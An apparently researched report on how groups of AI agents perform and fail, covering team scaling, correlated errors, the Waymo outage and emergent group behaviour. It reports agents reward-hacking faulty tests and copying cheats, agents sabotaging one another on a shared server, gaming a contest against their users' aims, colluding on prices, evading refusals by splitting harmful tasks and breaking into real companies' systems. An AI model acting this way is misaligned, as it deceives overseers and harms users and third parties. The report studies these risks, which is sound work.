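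Larger groups of agents often left more work unfinished. Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which are then merged into the main version. As the groups grew, the share of pull requests that agents merged fell, steeply so for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent worked only in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its changes. Sonnet 5 still did not produce a good game, since Anthropic found that all the models had poor taste in games and needed a lot of human direction.

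Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, with 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a lead agent with discussion among the others. The tools, instructions and total computing budget were the same throughout.

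| Type of task | Success rate, one agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to a single agent's score. On the financial tasks, a single agent scored 34.9 percent and the best team scored 63.1 percent. Averaged over all the tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than a single agent, but this average is nearly useless for predicting any particular case.

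The extreme results are easier to explain. A financial question divides naturally, so one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent crafts a wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe and placing the stone. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. Their messages took up tokens that a single agent would have used for the task.

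Kim and colleagues also suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This rule fits software repair and Minecraft, but on office tasks one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9 percent of the time. On command-line tasks, where a single agent was well below that threshold, the best team gained almost nothing. The rule looks like a rough tendency, and whether the work divides into separate parts seems to be a better guide to whether a team will help.

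Coordination also becomes expensive quickly. In the same study, the number of turns that a team of *n* agents took followed this formula:

turns ≈ 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

That gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with the 7 that a single agent took. The budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so ten agents would have about 30 tokens per turn, hardly enough for a sentence or two.

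Kim and colleagues' results are limited in how far they apply because the study tested whether it helps to divide a small, fixed budget among at most nine agents, using models from 2025 and earlier. A company that adds copies normally adds budget as well. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, each coordinated agent used about 600,000 tokens on average, more than a hundred times the budget Kim and colleagues gave a whole team.

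*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found a limit on team size, in this case for agents building web applications together. Teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, and larger teams used more tokens both per agent and in total. These results only measure token use, so a team of 20 might still be worthwhile if it built a better application.

### A $100,000 attack and 10,000 agents

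Some of the most impressive results from groups of agents are in fields where a computer can check the answer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Several agents running on Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, occasionally advised them on things like keeping track of ideas.

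The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. A second agent was essential to finding it. Two agents investigated the key idea, and one rejected it as infeasible while the other worked out how to use it. A single agent could easily have rejected the idea and missed the attack.

Anthropic could run the HAWK attack from start to finish, which made it fairly easy to verify. It could not do this for another result from the same project, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model took a week to find that attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it.

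The largest example is from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents proved that such a flow can break down. The agents ran on an unreleased model and finished 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

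The 10,000 agents worked together, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they did a lot of work between messages. OpenAI's researchers also directed the search, having some groups look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers added that solution to the prompts and moved agents over from other problems. Later, the researchers used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

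OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. About $6.5 million of that would be for Navier–Stokes. The prize for solving the problem is $1 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI does not intend to claim it.

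The result shows that a very large group of agents can solve a famous problem in four days, but not that the group had to be so large. OpenAI reports no run with fewer agents, and the model was still improving during the effort.

Published successes can also make problems look cheaper to solve than they are. When OpenAI released ten other mathematical proofs in the summer of 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If one attempt in 50 succeeded, the cost per proof, including failed attempts, would be closer to $100,000.

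### What a single attempt leaves out

A model that scores lower on one attempt can still be the better buy. On the software problems that Brown and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent on one try, and DeepSeek's model solved 15.9 percent. With five tries at every problem, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 percent, at a total cost of $10.80, compared with $51 for one try each with Claude. Prices and models have changed completely since 2024, but a buyer could be misled by single-attempt scores just as easily today.

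Testers could avoid this by reporting success rates at several budgets and how the system chose its final answer. A team's score needs more detail. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, complains that most benchmarks cannot show how much work agents duplicated or what happened when one got stuck. Two teams with the same score may therefore differ greatly in cost and reliability.

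For many tasks, testing a single attempt is still close to the right evaluation. A company that wants a month-end report needs one good version, and an accountant would have to read every extra draft. More copies also add little if the model gives the same wrong answer each time, or if each step of the task depends on the one before.

Single-attempt scores are most misleading about hacking, where an attacker may lose almost nothing by failing and can usually tell when an attempt has worked. To find out whether a model could break into a company's network, a tester should allow it hundreds of attempts, since an attacker could make that many and would need only one to succeed.

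## Errors that all copies share

A thousand copies of one model can have the same failure rate as a thousand accountants, but the copies are more likely to make the same mistake at once. On any given day, a few of the accountants will probably make a mistake, usually not the same one. A company running the copies may go weeks without an error and then find the same one in hundreds of files.

### Ten failures a day, or hundreds at once

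Suppose *n* instances each do one task a day, and each fails with probability *p*. The expected number of failures is *n* × *p*, whether or not the failures are connected. How much the number varies from day to day depends on the correlation between any two instances, *r*. It is 0 if one copy's failure doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all the copies always succeed or fail together. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected number, is:

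variance = *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Each instance contributes *p*(1 − *p*) by itself. It also contributes *r* times that amount for each of the *n* − 1 others, because their failures tend to coincide with its own. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day is from the average. For 1,000 copies that each fail 1 percent of the time:

| Correlation *r* | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Number of independent workers with the same variation in failure rate |
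|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 55 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 1 |

Among a thousand copies, even a correlation of 0.01 between failures triples the standard deviation of the failure rate compared with independent copies. At 0.3, the failure rate varies about as much as that of three independent workers, and adding more copies barely reduces this variation.

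The formula gives the size of the variation but not its pattern. With *r* = 0.3, about 307 copies might fail together on one day in 31, with no failures on other days. The same *r* could also mean that all 1,000 copies fail on one day in 333, with either ten failures or none on almost every other day. A company could probably survive 307 failures in a day about once a month, but the failure of all 1,000 copies about once a year might ruin it.

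The copies would score 99 percent on an ordinary benchmark in all these cases, because it averages over tasks. To see the difference, a tester could give two copies the same situations and count how often both fail. Both would fail about once in 10,000 situations if the failures were independent, and about 31 times if *r* were 0.3. Similarly, if one copy checked another's work and missed the errors it would have made itself, it would let through about 31 errors in 10,000 tasks when *r* is 0.3. An equally reliable but independent checker would let through about one.

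People's mistakes are not independent either. When a thousand employees share a faulty manual, many may make the same mistake, though some will ignore the manual.

### Agents that make the same choice

In the experiment where 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, the shared name did little harm. Anthropic found that agents also made similar choices in larger decisions. When it asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by calculating the paths of light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

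Another experiment shows how this can break a system. Agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate. They started programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Asking often is reasonable for an agent that has the queue to itself, so a test of a single agent might well have counted this tactic as a success.

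Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. That seems likely, but Anthropic reports no comparison with groups of people, and thirty human programmers might also have crowded the queue.

Agents can also fail together because they work in the same place. Anderson points out that many agents may work in the same code repository or visit the same popular website. If something there makes one agent misbehave, it could do the same to all of them. He argues that evidence that a model has no consistent bad goals is not enough to show that it is safe, because thousands of copies could still go wrong in the same situation. Cheating can also spread from one agent to another through contact.

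### Different models, same wrong answers

Models from different companies also make overlapping errors, so using several of them does not fully solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

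Newer results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right only 70 percent of the time but made independent errors, a majority would be right about 95 percent of the time. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gives no way to identify it.

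These agreement rates measure how often two models make the same mistake when both fail, so they are not values of *r*, which measures whether the models fail on the same tasks. Comparing the rates with random guessing also makes the agreement look more unusual than it is, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers and people fall for the same ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring *r*. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Without human forecasts on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the correlation comes from the models' similarity.

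Correlated judgments can affect people outside the company that uses the models. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. With the models, about 20 percent received none. Some of this overlap would occur without errors, because the firms had the same job description and 20 perfect recruiters would all have interviewed the same quarter. But an applicant whom the models misjudge is less likely to get an interview elsewhere.

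### Safer drivers in a fleet that can stop all at once

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has one of the best-documented records of software doing a human job. Like language-model agents, its cars run copies of the same software. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure includes an adjustment for crashes not reported to the police.

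The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81 percent. This agreement makes it hard to attribute the result to the company choosing a flattering method.

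The average is a much weaker guide to what happens when something unusual affects the whole fleet. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams.

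SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure seems to count stops instead of cars, and one car could have stopped several times. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages in Waymo's own data, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Either way, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

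Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for any one car, and it works as long as cars need help at different times. In the thousand-copy example, a help desk that can handle 25 failures a day would almost never be overwhelmed if the failures were independent. With *r* = 0.3, it could face more than 300 in a day. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo, because the company declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car.

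Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. He suggests this is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. A driving test for a single car would not cover this problem.

On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. If a human taxi driver had done the same, the state might have suspended one license. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones.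 ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) adds that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets too.

Waymo also issued two recalls, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and one because they failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo counted 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none with a collision or injury.

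Shared software has the advantage that a company can correct every copy at once, which no city can do with its human drivers. Waymo had fixed one of the two faults before it filed the recall. But a shared repair can also be incomplete in every copy. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall for much the same problem.

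None of these events would have changed the 82 percent figure much. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and a stalled car counts only if there is a crash. The comparison also combines results from many software versions. If a faulty version doubled the injury crash rate for a week in which the fleet drove five million miles, it would add about three crashes to a total of around 180. Waymo calculates its margins of error with a Poisson distribution, which treats crashes as independent, so the margins do not cover the risk of a single fault causing many crashes.

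Still, the known fleet-wide failures don't outweigh the safety benefit. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. To offset that, a single fault would have to cause an injury crash in almost one in five of its 4,488 cars. Passengers have good reason to trust the comparison with human drivers, but a city deciding how many robotaxis to allow also needs to know how its ambulances are affected when hundreds of robotaxis stop at once.

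### Mixing models, varying contexts and releasing in stages

A company can reduce correlated failures by running several different models. Suppose it splits the thousand copies equally between two models, with a correlation of 0.3 within each model and 0.1 between them. The standard deviation falls from 55 to 45. With five models it falls to 37. Adding more models can't bring it below about 32, because the correlation between models remains.

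Having several models do the same task and vote can also reduce errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a majority vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Voting can't help if the instructions are wrong, because every model may follow them correctly.

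Choosing models for their differences helps a little more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), choosing them this way removed about one in ten wrong answers under majority voting. The gain was small partly because models from 20 providers did not differ much. Mixing models also has a drawback if it means replacing some copies of the best model with a worse one. Mixing may make the most sense for monitors. Anderson recommends that the model watching a group of agents come from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor.

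Varying the context is easier, since a company can give copies of one model different instructions, tools or information. This should help when the copies only need to avoid making the same arbitrary choice. For example, agents in a crowded queue could each wait a random time before trying again. Different contexts are less promising for mistakes that come from the model itself. In the second study that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites, the choice of models mattered far more than the prompts or programming languages.

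In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its copies, watches the results and then expands the release. If 5 percent of a thousand copies get the update, a new fault can affect at most 50 of them directly. But the trial has to last long enough for the fault to appear. If a situation comes up once a year at random, a two-week trial has about a 4 percent chance of including it, and a citywide power cut is probably rarer than that. Most copies also keep running the old version during the trial, which is a problem when the update repairs a dangerous flaw.

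After the power cut, Waymo changed its system so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, and cars at dark traffic lights don't need to contact a remote assistant. This should prevent another backlog, but if the software misjudges dark intersections, many cars will make the same mistake before a person can catch it.

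## How groups of agents behave differently from single agents

Copies of one model can fail together even without communicating. When agents also read one another's work, bargain or compete for the same server, they can do things as a group that none of them would do alone. Researchers often say that safety does not *compose*, meaning that agents can each pass a safety test and still form a group that fails it.

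### Safe agents, unsafe pairs

Suppose a company has one agent that can open salary records but can't send anything outside the company, and another that can email outsiders but can't open the records. Neither can leak a salary alone, but together they can if the first can leave notes for the second.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turned this kind of example into a proof. Let cl(*A*) be everything an agent can eventually do if it starts with the abilities in *A*. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ together unlock a forbidden ability *f*, but neither does so alone, then:

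cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

The proof depends on some abilities requiring two or more others together. If one ability were always enough to unlock the next, combining two safe agents could never create a new danger. In a sample of 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools, 42.6 percent involved a joint requirement of this kind. Most of these requirements are harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check to book a flight, so the figure does not measure how often groups are dangerous.

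Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about the problem for decades. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the theory of computation and cites experiments in which the problem occurred. In one, models refused 88 to 96 percent of harmful tasks when they received the whole task, but only 6 to 17 percent when the researchers split each task into harmless-looking parts and sent the parts to separate sessions. According to Anderson, a hacking group used the same method with Claude in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

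The proofs show only that such failures are possible. Measuring how often they happen requires experiments with a control. A tester who sees a group misbehave should also run the same model alone, with the same task and information. If the lone agent misbehaves just as often, the group is not the cause. In the salary example, one agent with both permissions could also leak the records, and a tester could discover that without assembling a group.

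### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together | Two driverless cars both try to avoid a crash, but one keeps left and the other keeps right |
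| Conflict | Agents have different goals and end up with a result that is worse than they could have had | Every user's assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town, to decide later |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Sellers' agents keep prices high instead of undercutting one another |

They also tested the first kind by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each model followed the rules it was trained on, so a driving test with only one car would not have revealed the problem.

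Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing its own goal in ways that harm everyone else.

### Learning to cheat from a teammate

The largest set of experiments on contact between agents concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the test's designers did not intend. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and registered the designs in advance. (An agent that worked for four rounds counts four times, and about 80 percent of the total ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.)

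Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by adding a line that returned the test's wrong answer for that input. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic checker had labeled these "accepted" only if they passed the tests, so the accepted submissions were the ones that cheated.

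| What a GPT-5.6 Luna agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task only, working alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the tests, working alone | 44% |
| A real teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A planted cheat, labeled as a teammate's accepted work | 100% |
| The same cheat, labeled as the agent's own accepted work | 86% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

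Some of the cheating had nothing to do with being in a group. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to the sentence about acceptance, which had much the same effect on agents working alone.

With the instructions unchanged, adding one accepted cheat to an otherwise honest record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent. Agents copied a cheat nearly as often when the record presented it as their own earlier work, so having seen a cheat succeed seems to matter more than whether a teammate gets the credit for it. The code's real source made a much bigger difference than its stated source. In one comparison, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Working in a team exposes agents to successful cheats when they would rarely have come up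 with one themselves. A tester could therefore catch much of the problem by planting a file with a cheat in it for a single agent to find, as long as an agent wrote the cheat.

Anderson raises a similar question about the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face, because they probably would not have found their shared message board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat.

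Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and set up one agent in each to cheat. Every agent could see the code of six neighbors, this time without labels. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent of the time for the others.

The cheating did not always carry over to new problems. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. The rate was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Unlike a manager whose employee has picked up bad habits, a company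 can therefore undo most of the bad influence by starting a new instance.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so the result may not hold in other settings.

Psychologists have found that people, too, are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it, especially when the rule-breaking meets with approval. Vaid designed the experiments around that research, but none of them included people, so nobody knows whether a team of programmers would come near 94 percent.

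### Three agents on one server

To create a conflict, Anthropic told three agents running on the same model to rewrite the same program, on the same machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated this 120 times for each model.

The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement.

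Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of runs. In many of these truces, the agents removed their sabotage, apologized in writing and asked for a person to step in. This is strong evidence that incompatible orders don't make fighting unavoidable. It is weaker evidence that stronger models are more peaceful, because both Mythos models sometimes locked the other agents out before making peace.

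Agents can also make a truce without involving their users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to find the fastest version of the program. The agent working in the language Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favor Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned what their users had asked for.

Anthropic does not report testing a lone agent against an ordinary obstacle, such as an old maintenance script that kept undoing its work. An agent might attack the script just as aggressively. If so, the sabotage would reflect how the model treats obstacles in general, and a test with one agent would reveal it.

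Other conflicts can't occur without a group. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 15 situations in which groups might fail, often with only three to ten runs of each version. In one, three agents had to divide three necessary tasks among themselves. When two of the tasks offered little reward for the time they took, all three runs ended with a task unclaimed because each agent waited for another to take it, even though they knew the project would then fail.

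### Keeping prices up without an agreement

Collusion also requires at least two agents, so a single agent cannot serve as the control. The right comparison is with the price that competing sellers would charge.

Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which cost each of them 10. Each agent's goal was to maximize its own profit. In the standard version of this game, the seller with the lowest price gets all the business, and sellers who tie for lowest share it, so competition should push the price down to about 10.

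But the game has many rounds, which changes the incentives. Suppose three sellers all charge 15 for ten rounds, with one sale per round. If one of them undercuts the others in the first round and starts a price war, it earns almost 5 once and nothing afterward. If all three keep the price at 15, each earns:

10 × (15 − 10) ÷ 3 ≈ 16.7

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the cent.

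The second result is harder to interpret because sellers in perfect competition would also all charge the same price, 10, and Anthropic does not give the price at which these agents matched. Identical copies might also choose similar prices simply because they reason alike. A tester could check for this by hiding the other sellers' prices and seeing whether the agents still match.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar market with three sellers and public messages. They counted a run as collusion if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more, and 4 of 15 runs met this definition. Three of those four were among the five runs in which the prompt described the agents as patient and interested in long-term rewards. Five runs per prompt are too few to establish the effect of the wording.

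Training can also affect how agents behave in groups. Anderson reports that Claude formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation of competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared.

Human sellers fix prices too, and competition authorities often look for evidence of an agreement, such as messages. Agents that only follow a public price list would leave much less of this evidence.

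### When four agents know the answer between them

A group can also make a worse decision than any one member would have made with all the group's facts. Suppose four agents must hire either Ana or Ben. All four know the same three points in Ana's favor, and each also knows one point in Ben's favor that the others don't. Each agent therefore knows three points for Ana and one for Ben, even though the group as a whole has four for Ben and three for Ana.

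Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind about hiring, investments and property, with 400 runs per model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better of two options about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

In this experiment's single-agent control, one agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. The models could therefore weigh the evidence, and the groups failed because they didn't pool it. Human groups make the same mistake. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and someone with a fact the others don't have often keeps quiet or gives in once the others agree.

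Telling agents to trust one another more would not be a safe remedy, because an agent that believes every lone dissenter will also believe one that is lying. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

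Groups also give too much weight to rank. Huang and colleagues built a chain of five agents that had to choose a medical treatment. The second agent recommended the right plan, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The final decision was correct in all ten runs. When the researchers told the last two agents that the doctor was highly experienced, the decision was wrong in all ten runs, even though they also told those agents that authorities can be wrong.

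Hospitals and airlines have also had accidents because junior staff did not challenge a senior colleague. But a single agent that read both recommendations and the praise for the doctor might have deferred to him too. Huang and colleagues showed that groups of agents can fail in these familiar ways, but they mostly compared different versions of a group, so it is often unclear whether the group caused the failure.

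### Whose job is it to object?

Some of the best evidence on that question comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In this study, Anthropic researchers gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to an organization of agents running on the same model. Ten were consulting assignments based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One involved a bank that wanted higher profits from its loans. The other two tasks were software projects. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent the list of roles in the consulting firm and had it act out the discussion by itself.

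With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations' proposals were better for business than the single agent's but less ethical, judged by principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average ethics rating was 0.38 for the organizations' work and 0.72 for the single agent's. The single agent also refused more assignments, but refusals explained only about 22 percent of the gap.

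The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work into narrow parts, and an agent that only had to prepare financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was legal. When other agents objected by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. Human organizations have both problems. Psychologists call people's tendency to leave a problem to someone else when others are around "diffusion of responsibility".

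The two software tasks are less convincing. In one, the agents had to recommend news articles that would get many views, and the researchers had given false stories more views on average. Any system that got better at this task would tend to recommend more false stories, whether or not it had stopped considering ethics.

The gap also depends heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and almost vanished on the other software task, which concerned intensive care, but it did not shrink on the news task. Shen and colleagues found a gap in only a few scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. A better-behaved model can therefore make a better-behaved organization, but a company can't be sure without testing the organization. Few developers seem to run such tests. In August 2026, Anderson found hardly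 any tests of groups in the system cards that companies publish with new models.

### Which failures are easy to prevent?

Some harmful influence between agents is easy to stop. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents. They put six agents on a coding project and instructed one to spread a belief. The beliefs tested ranged from a love of whales to the view that AI should dominate people. To find wording that spread well, they had another model rewrite the instructions over several generations and kept the most successful versions.

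Even so, the harmful ideas generally spread less well than the harmless ones. The call for AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Agents with a short warning in their instructions were almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now.

Warnings were less reliable against cheating. When an honest agent in Vaid's experiments told the team about the faulty test and the rule, only 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat. When the checker had already accepted the cheat, 82 percent copied it despite the same warning. This is probably because a strange ideology distracts an agent from its task, while a cheat appears to help. If so, companies should worry less about agents converting one another to a cause and more about shortcuts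 that the companies' own systems reward.

Most of these simulations also used identical copies of an agent. Groups in real use are more varied, so they should find it harder to settle on the same price or copy the same trick. But differences between agents can also cause failures, as they did with the two cars in the driving experiment.

The resemblance to human groups is useful because people have long worked out remedies for the problems groups have. Airlines train junior crew to speak up, and courts protect lone witnesses but give less weight to testimony from those with something to gain. Some of these remedies are easier to apply to agents than to people. A company can remove the word "senior" from every message before the next agent reads it, or require each agent to write down the facts only it has before the discussion starts. It can also give all the facts to one agent, which worked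 better than any group in Anthropic's hiring decisions.

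## Cases in which comparison with people misled testers

Testers who set an exam for people can leave many rules unstated, because they assume that candidates in separate rooms will work alone and that a security expert who strays into a stranger's computer will stop. In 2026, several tests of AI agents left out precautions that people would not have needed, and agents broke into real companies' systems. The comparison with people explains part of what went wrong, but technical mistakes and the models' training also contributed a good deal.

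### Separate test runs that became one project

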